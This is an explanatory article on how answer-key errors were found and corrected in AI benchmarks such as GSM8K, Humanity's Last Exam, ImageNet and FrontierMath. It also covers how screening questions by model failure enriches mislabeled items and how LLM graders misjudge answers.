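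AIR-Bench, a safety test that Truong and colleagues also examined, includes a prompt asking for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" is slang for a woman, and the prompt tests whether a model will write a negative stereotype of one. Models that didn't know the slang wrote harmless stories about birds and scored better.

The researchers applied the method to nine tests, using the results of 40 to 91 models on each. They ranked the questions by tetrachoric correlation and gave the 50 most suspicious from each test to reviewers, including two medical professionals for the medical tests and a native speaker for a Thai exam. On the test where the method worked best, the reviewers confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 questions, or 84%. *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, mistakenly gives 84% as the rate across all nine tests.

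Even so, the statistics miss many flaws. On GSM8K, where earlier reviewers had already marked the bad questions, each statistic found some that the others missed. A sound question may also correlate negatively with the rest if the test measures several skills and models that are good at one tend to be bad at another. The method worked better with more models from more developers, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. Others can repeat the calculation with their released data, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, which cover 180 models and 21,905 questions.

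### How much of GSM8K was flawed

Stanford AI Lab's summary of the project gives GSM8K's error rate as up to 5%, "a total of 88 questions", but the researchers used 997 GSM8K questions, and 88 of 997 is 8.8%. The 5% figure comes from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025), which presents cleaned "platinum" versions of 15 tests. However, a table in that paper lists 27 flawed questions in a GSM8K sample of 300, which is 9%. About 9% is therefore the better estimate of the share of questions that are ambiguous or have wrong keys. Using the new statistics, a reviewer found 16 flawed questions that the earlier cleaning had missed.

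Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rose from third-lowest to second-highest on GSM8K after the benchmark's revision. Correcting or deleting 88 questions can change a model's score by at most about nine percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 could rise that far only if the models had very similar scores or if the revision also fixed the grading.

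The researchers had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 GSM8K questions, then checked them by hand and found about 30 flawed. Roughly 28 of these had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. The grading faults came from the scoring program of one leaderboard, Stanford's HELM, and another program might not have them. DeepSeek-R1 may therefore have ranked low more because of how it wrote its answers than because of wrong labels.

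### Land and Bikel's audit

The Rasch model is the simplest form of item response theory, a family of methods that estimate test takers' ability and the properties of questions from the same results. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) gave 114 models seven benchmarks with 20,986 questions and used a more complex form of the theory to look for wrong labels. Three of the benchmarks are factual, including a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. The other four are preference tests, in which a model picks the best of two or more responses to a request and the label marks the response it should pick.

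In their version, the probability that a model matches the key is

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

As before, θ is the model's ability, but b is now the question's difficulty. The value of a determines how sharply the probability changes with ability. The probability approaches c, usually the chance of a lucky guess, at very low ability and the ceiling d at very high ability.

If the answer key is correct, d should be close to 1. Take a four-option question with c = 0.25, a = 2 and b = 0. If d = 1, a weak model (θ = −2) matches the key 26% of the time and a strong one (θ = 2) matches it 99% of the time. If d = 0, the weak model matches the key about 25% of the time by guessing, but the strong model almost never does, because it keeps choosing another option.

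Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from 16,300 questions on which stronger models generally did better. Keeping those abilities fixed, they fitted two curves to each question, with d = 1 and d = 0, and compared their log-likelihoods, which measure how well each curve accounts for the results. They flagged a question if the d = 0 curve fitted better, and ranked the flagged questions by the size of the difference. They flagged 874 questions, a little under 5% of those they fitted.

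GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the labels in the top 200 to be wrong, a figure that leaves out questions on which either answer was defensible. It had read arguments from strong models for and against each label. If strong models share a mistake, GPT-5.4 may share it too. The researchers read the most suspicious questions themselves, except those from one expert-level science test. They found that GPT-5.4 caught many real errors but sometimes defended a label that was only one of two acceptable answers. Across all 874 flagged questions, it judged 81% of the labels wrong or debatable, compared with 3% for unflagged questions.

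Most of the signal comes from the strongest models. Simply counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the answer key gave 91.5% precision in the top 200, not far below the full method's.

The method flagged only five of about 1,300 GSM8K questions. A multiple-choice format eliminates most grading faults, and the method can't detect an ambiguous question if strong models read it as the key's author did. One of the five has a plainly wrong key. Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the key gives their total for 30 days as 150 instead of 240. Another question can be read two ways. James pays $15 for the first paid hour of a carriage rental, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". For three paid hours the key gives $75 (15 + 30 + 30), but most models, including all the strongest reasoning models, answered $105 (15 + 30 + 60). Land and Bikel find the models' reading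 more natural, but they class the question as debatable rather than mislabeled.

They also found that benchmark makers copy errors from one test to the next. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, includes a calculus problem about prey dropped by a hawk. The correct distance is 209.1 meters, but after MMLU-Pro's makers expanded the problem to ten options, the answer key gave 198.7. JudgeBench, a preference test, then copied the question and its wrong key. Corrections spread less easily than errors. Sanmi Koyejo, who worked on *Fantastic Bugs*, told Stanford HAI that benchmark developers' reactions had been "mixed" because many see the need for better measurement but hesitate to commit to continual repairs.

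### A model that agreed with the wrong keys

Known wrong labels can help show which models have seen a test before, because a model that works out its answers has no particular reason to repeat the key's mistake. Teachers suspect copying for the same reason when two students hand in the same odd wrong answer. In a choice between two responses, random guessing would match a wrong key half the time, compared with never for a perfect judge.

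Six of the 114 models were reward models, which developers train to score other models' responses. On flagged questions from the preference tests, one of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from the same public sources that benchmark makers use, so the test questions may have been among them. They may also have tuned it to do well on these benchmarks. The developers have not released the training data, so Land and Bikel could not check. Land and Bikel call the agreement a reason to investigate and "not proof of contamination".

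Reward models may have matched the wrong keys without having seen them. On the hard chat questions of RM-Bench, one of the preference tests, the key marks a very short response as better than a detailed one that contains an error. The short response is often too short to be useful, and the method flagged 32% of these questions. A reward model that had learned to score long answers lower could match many of these bad keys, much as the image model EVA-02 reproduced ImageNet labels that had been rejected after learning from similar ones. On the factual tests, where a preference for short answers would not help a model match the key, reward models did not match wrong keys unusually often.

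Gema and colleagues had noticed a similar possible sign of memorization in MMLU. In professional law and formal logic, models matched the key at least as often on flawed questions as on sound ones. But most of the flawed questions in those subjects have several correct options, so a model could match the key without having seen it.

Testing models on new questions gives better evidence that they had seen GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K and on a new set of problems of similar difficulty. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new set, and models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own questions tended to lose more. The leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop.

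### When strong models share a mistake

All these methods assume that strong models rarely make the same mistake. In the invented table above, models A, B and C disagreed with the key on question 3, while D and E matched it. The key could be wrong, or it could be right, with A, B and C sharing a misconception and D and E making lucky guesses. Both cases would produce the same results, so no statistic computed from those results could distinguish them.

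Land and Bikel found likely false alarms in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, each of which two independent experts had to answer correctly before it was included. The method flagged six of the 165 questions. Weak models had answered these almost at random, while strong models had settled on the same plausible alternative to the key. Because only specialists can judge these questions, the researchers assumed that the keys were right and counted all six flags as false alarms. One or two of the keys may still be wrong. But the method flagged GPQA questions about as often as other questions (4% against 5%), so a flag is much weaker evidence of a wrong key on a test that experts have checked carefully. The cybersecurity audit described earlier also found that the key was usually right.

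Adding models helps only if they make different mistakes. Land and Bikel left out models whose results nearly matched another model's, but the rest still shared training data and methods, so 114 models provide less evidence than 114 independent models would.

Models may also share assumptions that the examiner does not. A question in the Thai exam asks what a doctor hurrying to an emergency should do when the national anthem begins and everyone is expected to stand still. The answer key's choice is to run by a route where nobody will see. Truong and colleagues think it is morally better to ignore the anthem and take the fastest route, and they classify the question as ambiguous. Even if every model agreed with them, that would not settle which answer a Thai examiner should accept.

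### Questions on which every model contradicts the key

The statistics can't rank questions on which every model contradicts the key, though these might seem the most suspicious. If strong and weak models all miss a question, the results don't vary with ability, and the correlation with the total score is undefined. Land and Bikel therefore removed 1,685 questions on which all the models, not counting the reward models, gave the same answer. In 27 of these, that answer contradicted the key.

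The researchers read all 27 by hand and judged 22 of the labels wrong and the other five debatable. When the request was for an escargot recipe, for instance, the labeled answer was a one-sentence summary rather than a full recipe with quantities and an oven temperature. All 27 come from preference tests, and many have this same fault, so they are weak evidence of what unanimity would mean in chemistry or law.

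Every model had matched the key on nearly all the other questions they removed. Nobody reviewed those questions, although some of the keys could be wrong. Vendrow and colleagues inspected a question only if at least one model had missed it. They acknowledge that this method could also miss wrong keys, and they describe their error counts as lower bounds.

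## Humanity's Last Exam: questions kept because models failed them

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) accepted a question only if leading models' answers differed from the answer key. Guo calls this kind of rule a failure screen. HLE treated such disagreement as a mark of quality, but a key that every model contradicts may well be wrong.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. They wanted a harder test because the best models already scored above 90% on MMLU. The exam has 2,500 public questions. Mathematics makes up 41% of them, and the rest range from medicine to the translation of ancient inscriptions. About three-quarters require a short exact answer, and the others are multiple choice.

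### How a question got in

Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the makers' article in *Nature*. Each contributor supplied a question, its answer and an explanation of the solution. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the article.

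A question had to pass three stages:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried to answer it, along with o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. All of them had to fail a short-answer question. On a multiple-choice question one model could succeed, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.
2. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees graded the question and suggested improvements.
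3. The organizers and reviewers they had trained approved the best questions. They narrowed the field to about 6,000 candidates, from which they drew the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

Reviewers did not have to establish that an answer was right. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, the preprint of the *Nature* article, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) excused them from fully verifying a rationale if that would take more than five minutes. The *Nature* version omits the time limit but confirms that reviewers concentrated on whether a question followed the guidelines. Five minutes is enough to see that a question is clear and has a short answer, but rarely enough to solve a problem that the writer chose for being hard. The makers relied on a public "bug bounty" after the release to catch the main errors.

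### Why the screen favors wrong keys

Suppose a contributor writes an easy question and gets the answer wrong. The models all answer correctly, but the screen marks them wrong because their answers don't match the key, and it accepts the question as one that defeats frontier AI. If the contributor had known the right answer, the screen would have rejected the question.

A sound question passes the screen only if it is hard for the models, but a short-answer question with a wrong answer key almost always passes, because a model can match the key only by making the same mistake. The screen therefore removes a much larger share of sound questions than of faulty ones.

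The prizes added to the pressure. A contributor whose question was too easy could change it and try again, and the new version could pass the screen because the problem was deeper or because the wording was confusing. Even an honest contributor who tries ten variations and submits the one that the models fail is unintentionally searching for flawed questions as well as hard ones.

A later cleaning step had a similar bias. To remove questions that anyone could look up, the makers found those that a model answered correctly only with web search, then checked them by hand. If the answer key contradicts the published literature, a web search will tend to lead a model away from the key, and the question will not be checked.

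### What FutureHouse found in chemistry and biology

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its agents on HLE and found the questions puzzling. In July 2025 it published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Specialists in the two fields, helped by FutureHouse's own AI tools, examined each answer and its rationale. For 29% of the questions (95% confidence interval ±3.7 points), they found evidence in peer-reviewed papers that directly conflicted with the answer.

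The best-known example asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element that physicists first made that year. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it have ever existed, that theory predicts it is a solid, not a gas, that it may be too reactive to count as noble, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases omit it. A model that answered radon, the rarest noble gas in nature, would be marked wrong.

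Another question asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after it is opened in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US pharmacy standard as allowing one hour only for single-dose vials, so an ampule must be used immediately. They noticed that AI research tools often repeat the one-hour answer, probably because of a misleading slide in an online presentation. A model could therefore match the key by relying on the same poor source as the question's writer.

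The evidence is weaker for a question about what adult snakeflies eat. The answer key gives nectar, and FutureHouse found reports of nectar feeding only for related insects. Not finding a report for snakeflies doesn't contradict the key.

FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models fail, which it thought had produced trick questions that confused even their writers. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* described the figure as the share of wrong or misleading answers. This goes somewhat further than the audit, which compared answers with published papers. Papers can be mistaken, and they often conflict with one another. FutureHouse also had a stake in using the literature as its standard, since an agent that searches the literature loses points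 whenever the answer key disagrees with it.

### How the exam's makers replied

Humanity's Last Exam describes its own estimates as rates of "expert disagreement". Before the release, its makers ran two audits of 200 questions each, in which students from leading US universities solved the questions in full. The organizers, the auditors and the question writers discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After the first audit, the makers removed or revised questions with similar faults. Their final estimate of disagreement for the public set was 15.4%.

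Humanity's Last Exam reports another review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, commissioned in response to FutureHouse. The review found a disagreement rate of about 18%, which rose to 25% on the same questions if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count against an answer key. FutureHouse's interval runs from about 25% to 33%, so much of the gap between the two estimates may come from the rule for counting dissent, although the two reviews did not cover identical sets of questions.

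*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives three reasons for the more lenient rule. In several cases, one reviewer knew of essential information, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders cannot easily look up. Some multiple-choice questions ask which option is most plausible, but outside reviewers had looked for an answer that the literature supported independently.

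The argument about the forgotten paper is a good one, but the paper that only one reviewer knows may refute the answer key rather than support it. Requiring several reviewers to dissent protects the key in both cases. The appeal to unpublished experiments is also weak, because if nobody else can check a key, readers have only the word of the person who wrote it, and that person had a financial reason to submit a question that models failed. The point about plausible options can apply only to the 24% of the exam that is multiple choice.

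If even the lowest estimate is right and 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. The makers acknowledge such a "noise ceiling" and have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to update with corrections and new questions.

### Alibaba's repair of the whole exam

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. They work for Alibaba, many of them on the team that develops its Qwen models. In the third version of their paper, from February 2026, they classify 668 questions as sound in their released form, 1,143 as revised and 689 as uncertain.

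In the first stage, outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its rationale separately. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, and the researchers compared their answers with the answer key. Alibaba's reviewers then weighed both kinds of evidence and passed a question only if they had positive reason to think its wording and its answer were both correct. This stage produced the 668 sound questions.

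The second stage covered questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science that seemed repairable. Two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections that preserved what each question was meant to test. Models generated further corrections, selected among the candidates and checked the results. Alibaba's reviewers then chose a final version or moved the question to the uncertain group.

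More than 668 of the 2,500 questions are usable for scoring, because some of the revised questions had a flaw only in the rationale, which does not affect a score. The uncertain group contains many questions from engineering and the humanities, where the researchers did not attempt repairs because they could not reliably determine the answers.

The scores of seven models on the text-only questions give a better idea of the damage. "Changed questions" are those with a new wording or a new key:

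| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
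| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarize the gains as 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the changed questions, though DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5 overall. The ratio of the two gains gives a rough estimate of the share of questions that changed. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.0 on the changed questions. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up 9.95/38.0, or 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. The researchers therefore found faults worth correcting in the wording or key of about a quarter of the text-only questions. Some of these faults were in notation, so the share of wrong keys is lower.

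All seven models did better on the repaired questions than on the revised exam as a whole. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 52.5% on the repaired questions and 43.3% overall. One would expect this if many of the repaired questions were fairly easy and had entered the exam because their answer keys were wrong.

Models may also score higher on the repaired questions because they took part in the repair. They helped identify suspect keys and propose new ones, so the researchers were more likely to find an error when models could solve the question. The researchers may also have adopted some wrong answers that models favored. Zhai and colleagues guarded against this by leaving the final decision to people and not treating agreement among models as proof. But because the models influenced the new keys, their higher scores cannot confirm that those keys are right.

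Alibaba also has a commercial interest in how Qwen compares with other models, but the table shows no sign of favoritism. Four of the other six models gained more than Qwen3-Max, and the ranking stayed the same except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max, which had been tied, separated slightly.

Some corrections are more certain than others. In a geometry problem, the original formula failed when the researchers checked small cases, and anyone with the training can derive the correct one, n(n + 1)/2. The answer key for a medical question had located the cause of a complete palsy of the nerve that moves the eye in the reticular formation, a network running through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, where the nerve's nucleus lies.

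A computer science question is more debatable. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by letting a draft model propose text, which the main model accepts or rejects. The question concerned the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used as both the draft and the main model. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics processors can produce slightly different numbers in the two roles. The researchers changed it to exactly 1, since the rule for accepting a proposed word depends on the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and identical models give a ratio of 1. The new answer is correct in theory, but the original writer may have been describing real hardware, in which case the question needed clearer wording more than a new answer.

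Wrong answer keys had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the repair. Models were also slightly less confident in questions with faulty wording, and their average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points once the researchers fixed it. This small difference might help reviewers decide which questions to check.

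### Measuring the effect on ImageNet

Humanity's Last Exam did not publish the draft questions that models answered correctly, so nobody can directly compare error rates before and after screening for model failures. Guo was able to make this comparison for ImageNet by applying failure screens to its 50,000 validation images and checking which labels ReImageNet, the 2026 relabeling, had rejected.

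The strictest screen kept only the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels missed. The 61% error rate mentioned earlier is for the 1,833 of these on which annotators had reached a decision, compared with 11.1% for the validation set as a whole. Guo relates the quantities by a formula:

θ = πc / f

Here π is the share of labels that are wrong before the screen, c is the share of wrongly labeled images that survive it, f is the share of all images that survive it, and θ is the share of survivors with wrong labels. The numerator is the share of the original images that are mislabeled and survive, and dividing by f converts it to a share of the survivors.

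For the strictest screen, π is 0.111, f is 1,892/50,000 (about 0.038), and θ is 0.61. c is therefore 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, or about 0.21. About 5,550 of the 50,000 images had wrong labels, and about 1,150 of those passed the screen. About 740 of the 44,450 correctly labeled images, or 1.7%, also passed. The screen removed most of the mislabeled images, but a mislabeled image was still about 12 times as likely to pass as a correctly labeled one.

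When only one classifier, a ResNet-50, had to fail on an image for it to be kept, a quarter of the images remained, and 28% of those were mislabeled. Each time Guo tightened the screen enough to halve the number of images kept, the mislabeled share grew by a factor of about 1.4.

Only 11% of the images the strictest screen kept were the kind that make a screen worthwhile, showing a single, correctly labeled object that no classifier could name. Many of the others had a correct label but showed several objects. When Guo instead selected the same number of images by taking those whose labels the classifiers gave the lowest probability, 58% had wrong labels. The two sets shared 77% of their images. Northcutt and colleagues had used a similar signal to find labels that needed checking, while a failure screen keeps such images to test ability.

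The formula used for ImageNet also applies to written exams, but with different figures. On HLE, c should be much higher than 0.21. A mislabeled photograph was removed if any of 66 classifiers picked its wrong label from a list of 1,000, and these classifiers had learned from labels with the same kinds of mistakes. On HLE, a question with a wrong key was removed only if one of at most six models gave that particular wrong answer, usually without any options to choose from. Suppose every wrong key survived, so c was 1. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the screen, so f was about 0.19. If contributors had made a mistake in only 5% of their drafts, 0.05/0.19, or about 27%, of the keys that passed the screen would have been wrong. Human review should then have removed some of them. Even so, a careful group of experts could have produced an error rate like the one FutureHouse found.

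As models make fewer mistakes, wrong labels can account for a larger share of their apparent failures. CIFAR-10 is an easier image test on which modern classifiers seldom fail, and only 0.8% of its labels conflict with the most common human answer. But Guo's strictest screens left between 13 and 36 images, about half of them mislabeled.

### Why ImageNet-A is an exception

Not all benchmarks built from model failures have unusually many wrong labels. For ImageNet-Hard, researchers kept images that one model could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. By ReImageNet's labels, 32% of the images it took from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A, a set of web photographs that an older classifier had misclassified, turned out much better. One annotator labeled 200 of its images without seeing any model's answers and could reach a decision on 140. Of these, 10%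 had wrong labels (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). The rate for ImageNet as a whole is 11.1%, so Guo found no measurable increase in wrong labels.

The sample is small, and the rate could be much higher. If all 60 undecided images had wrong labels, it would be 37%. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, helped little. Counting only images that both called mislabeled, they caught one of the errors the annotator had found.

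Part of the explanation is that ImageNet-A covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes, and its screen let the classifier choose only among those. When Guo applied a version of this rule to ImageNet's validation images, only 2.3% passed, and 24.1% of those had wrong labels. A screen that strict would normally have left about 60% with wrong labels. But 24.1% is still well above the 6.5% error rate for those classes before the screen, so the restriction alone cannot explain why the published set is cleaner. After the ImageNet-A screen, people selected clear pictures of single objects, which probably removed many of the bad labels.

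Guo tried a similar remedy on ImageNet, using 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had missed. A separate group of 36 models scored 22% on them, and about half of these models' errors were on images with wrong labels. Guo then kept only the 444 images that were labeled in both ReImageNet and the earlier relabeling, ReaL, as showing the original labeled object and nothing else from the list. The same models scored 44% on those. Some of the increase comes from leaving out correctly labeled images with several objects, but the models still failed on more than half of the images whose labels people had confirmed twice.

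## FrontierMath: research mathematics with errors in 42% of problems

Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to check a problem fully if that would take more than five minutes, so its errors are not very surprising. FrontierMath, a set of 350 unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, had stricter controls. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, other experts reviewed them, and Epoch AI had a sample reviewed again. Epoch AI still had to correct or remove 42% of the problems in June 2026.

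### How the test works

More than 60 mathematicians, including professors and Fields medalists, helped create FrontierMath (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. When the test came out, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The finished version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI published 12 of the 350 problems.

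A model can reason at length and run code before it submits a short Python function that returns its answer. A program compares the result with the gold label and gives one point or none. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly.

This design can make errors in the answer key hard to spot, because a small slip early in the problem author's solution may produce a wrong twelve-digit number that looks as plausible as the right one.

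OpenAI paid for the test and can see most of it, so its models may have learned the answer key, including its errors. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with results on those whose solutions Epoch AI withheld. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second. In Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant.

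### From one error in 20 to 42%

In 2024, second reviews of a random sample of problems found errors in about 1 in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues considered this comparable to the error rates of ImageNet and other major benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gave an original estimate of 7%, which included fatal ambiguities and faults in the grading program as well as wrong answer keys. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

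Two more faults turned up in January 2026, both in Tier 4. The first was in the grading program. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that regrading the stored answers gave credit to GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2. The second was in the wording of a problem. Epoch AI corrected it and retested every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, but only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* says that these two "should have been credited with solving both" problems, but the grader had rejected correct answers only in the first case. In the second, the models solved the corrected problem on a new attempt.

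Epoch AI also fixed the wording of a public problem that did not ask what its author had intended. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written, answering 281718171540.

On May 11, 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, but waited for a human review before changing the scores. It released version 2 on June 12. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the number of corrections and removals:

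| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share changed or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The changelog does not include the share of AI flags that the human reviewers upheld, so it's impossible to say how accurate the AI review was. About a third of the 350 problems, or 117, were flagged in May, but the final count of faulty problems was 147, so at least 30 or so were not among those flagged. Either the reviewers found more fatal errors, or they also fixed some lesser ones.

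The new error count casts doubt on an earlier estimate of how many problems were too hard for models. By October 2025, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. Epoch AI guessed that repeated attempts would raise the share solved to no more than 70%, allowed 10% for errors, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time. Since 43% of the problems in those tiers have errors, many that seemed too hard were probably just faulty.

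### Why expert review missed the errors

Epoch AI asked its reviewers to verify correctness, look for ambiguities and assess difficulty. Solving a problem from scratch could have taken days, so most reviewers probably read the author's solution instead. That is a much weaker check, because a reader who follows someone else's argument can easily accept an unstated assumption or a miscounted case that would have caused trouble in an independent attempt.

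The second reviews seem to have had the same weakness. If their sample was typical of the finished test, they caught only about one in eight of the errors that Epoch AI later fixed (5% against 42%). The comparison is rough because mathematicians were still adding problems in 2024, and the later ones may have been worse.

Models can attempt every problem from scratch many times, at a small fraction of the cost. This didn't help find errors in 2024, when models failed nearly every problem. By 2026 they could solve most of the problems without errors, so a model's answer repeatedly differing from the answer key had become a good reason to check the key.

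### What a score of 94% would have meant on the old key

All models scored higher on version 2, and the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro had set records of 50% and 38% on the old version, but the corrections may not explain the whole difference, since Claude Fable 5 is also a newer model.

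Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that models had reached 94% by September. If correct answers to the faulty problems in the original test earned no points, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%, and a model that solved 94% of the sound problems would have scored about 55%. Faulty problems would have accounted for 42 of the 45 points the model lost. The maximum possible score was probably somewhat above 58%, because a badly worded problem may still lead people to the intended answer.

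An actual score of 94% on the old key would have been alarming. Faulty problems made up 42% of the benchmark, so the model would have had to match the key on faulty problems making up at least 36% of the benchmark. It could not have done this by guessing, so it would most likely have seen the answers.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* now lists a best score of 100% on version 2 of Tier 4. Because the answers are so hard to guess, this score is also good evidence that the corrected keys are right, though it would be stronger evidence if AI had played no part in the corrections. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* showed no further corrections as of November 17, 2026.

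### When the grader is wrong

FrontierMath's grader only compares mathematical objects in a fixed format, yet it failed on at least one problem. Other tests accept free-form answers and use a language model to check whether each is equivalent to the gold label.

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of grading on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician read all the problem statements twice and edited 647 (14.6%) to produce Omni-MATH-2. Many of the edits fixed formatting or restored missing information, so the 14.6% is not comparable to FrontierMath's 42%. The researchers did not systematically check the gold labels. They set aside 247 problems that were defective or unsuited to the graders, such as those that depended on an image or asked for a proof.

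Five models answered the remaining 4,181 problems. Omni-Judge, a grader trained by Omni-MATH's makers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini each scored the answers. The two graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. They found 11 wrong or incomplete gold labels and three unclear problems. With those 14 cases excluded, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent.

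In one case the gold label was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n. GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. For n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and GPT-5's formula gives 20/3, which rounds up to 7. The mathematicians confirmed that the two agree for every n, but Omni-Judge had marked the answer wrong because the expressions looked different.

The audit covered only cases in which the graders disagreed, so the 96.4% is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate. If the sample was typical, Omni-Judge misgraded about 280 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers, or nearly 7%, plus any on which both graders made the same mistake. Some errors raised GPT-5's score and others lowered it, so its total barely changed with the grader. But on the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge gave Gemini 3 Pro a score 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked first overall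 only when GPT-5 mini was the grader.

GPT-5 mini had trouble grading answers to the problems that the researchers had set aside. For 28 of the 61 problems with images, GPT-5 correctly replied that it did not have enough information, since the figure or table was missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

Even a capable grader will repeat an error in the answer key if it is told to trust the key. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The gold label listed four pairs, (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 answered that the solutions are all pairs with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1), and GPT-5 mini marked this wrong, as its instructions required. But the pair (9, 2) also works, since 9² + 2² = 85 = 5 × (9 × 2 − 1).

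### Derivations and proofs

A reader can see that this gold label is incomplete by checking the pair (9, 2), which takes a few seconds and requires no trust in GPT-5. Most disputes in mathematics are harder to settle, but a model can usually supply a derivation with its answer. A mathematician can compare this with the author's solution and look for the first step where they differ. An image classifier that labels a tiger a cheetah provides no such derivation to check. A model's disagreement with the label therefore carries more weight in mathematics, provided that someone checks the model's work.

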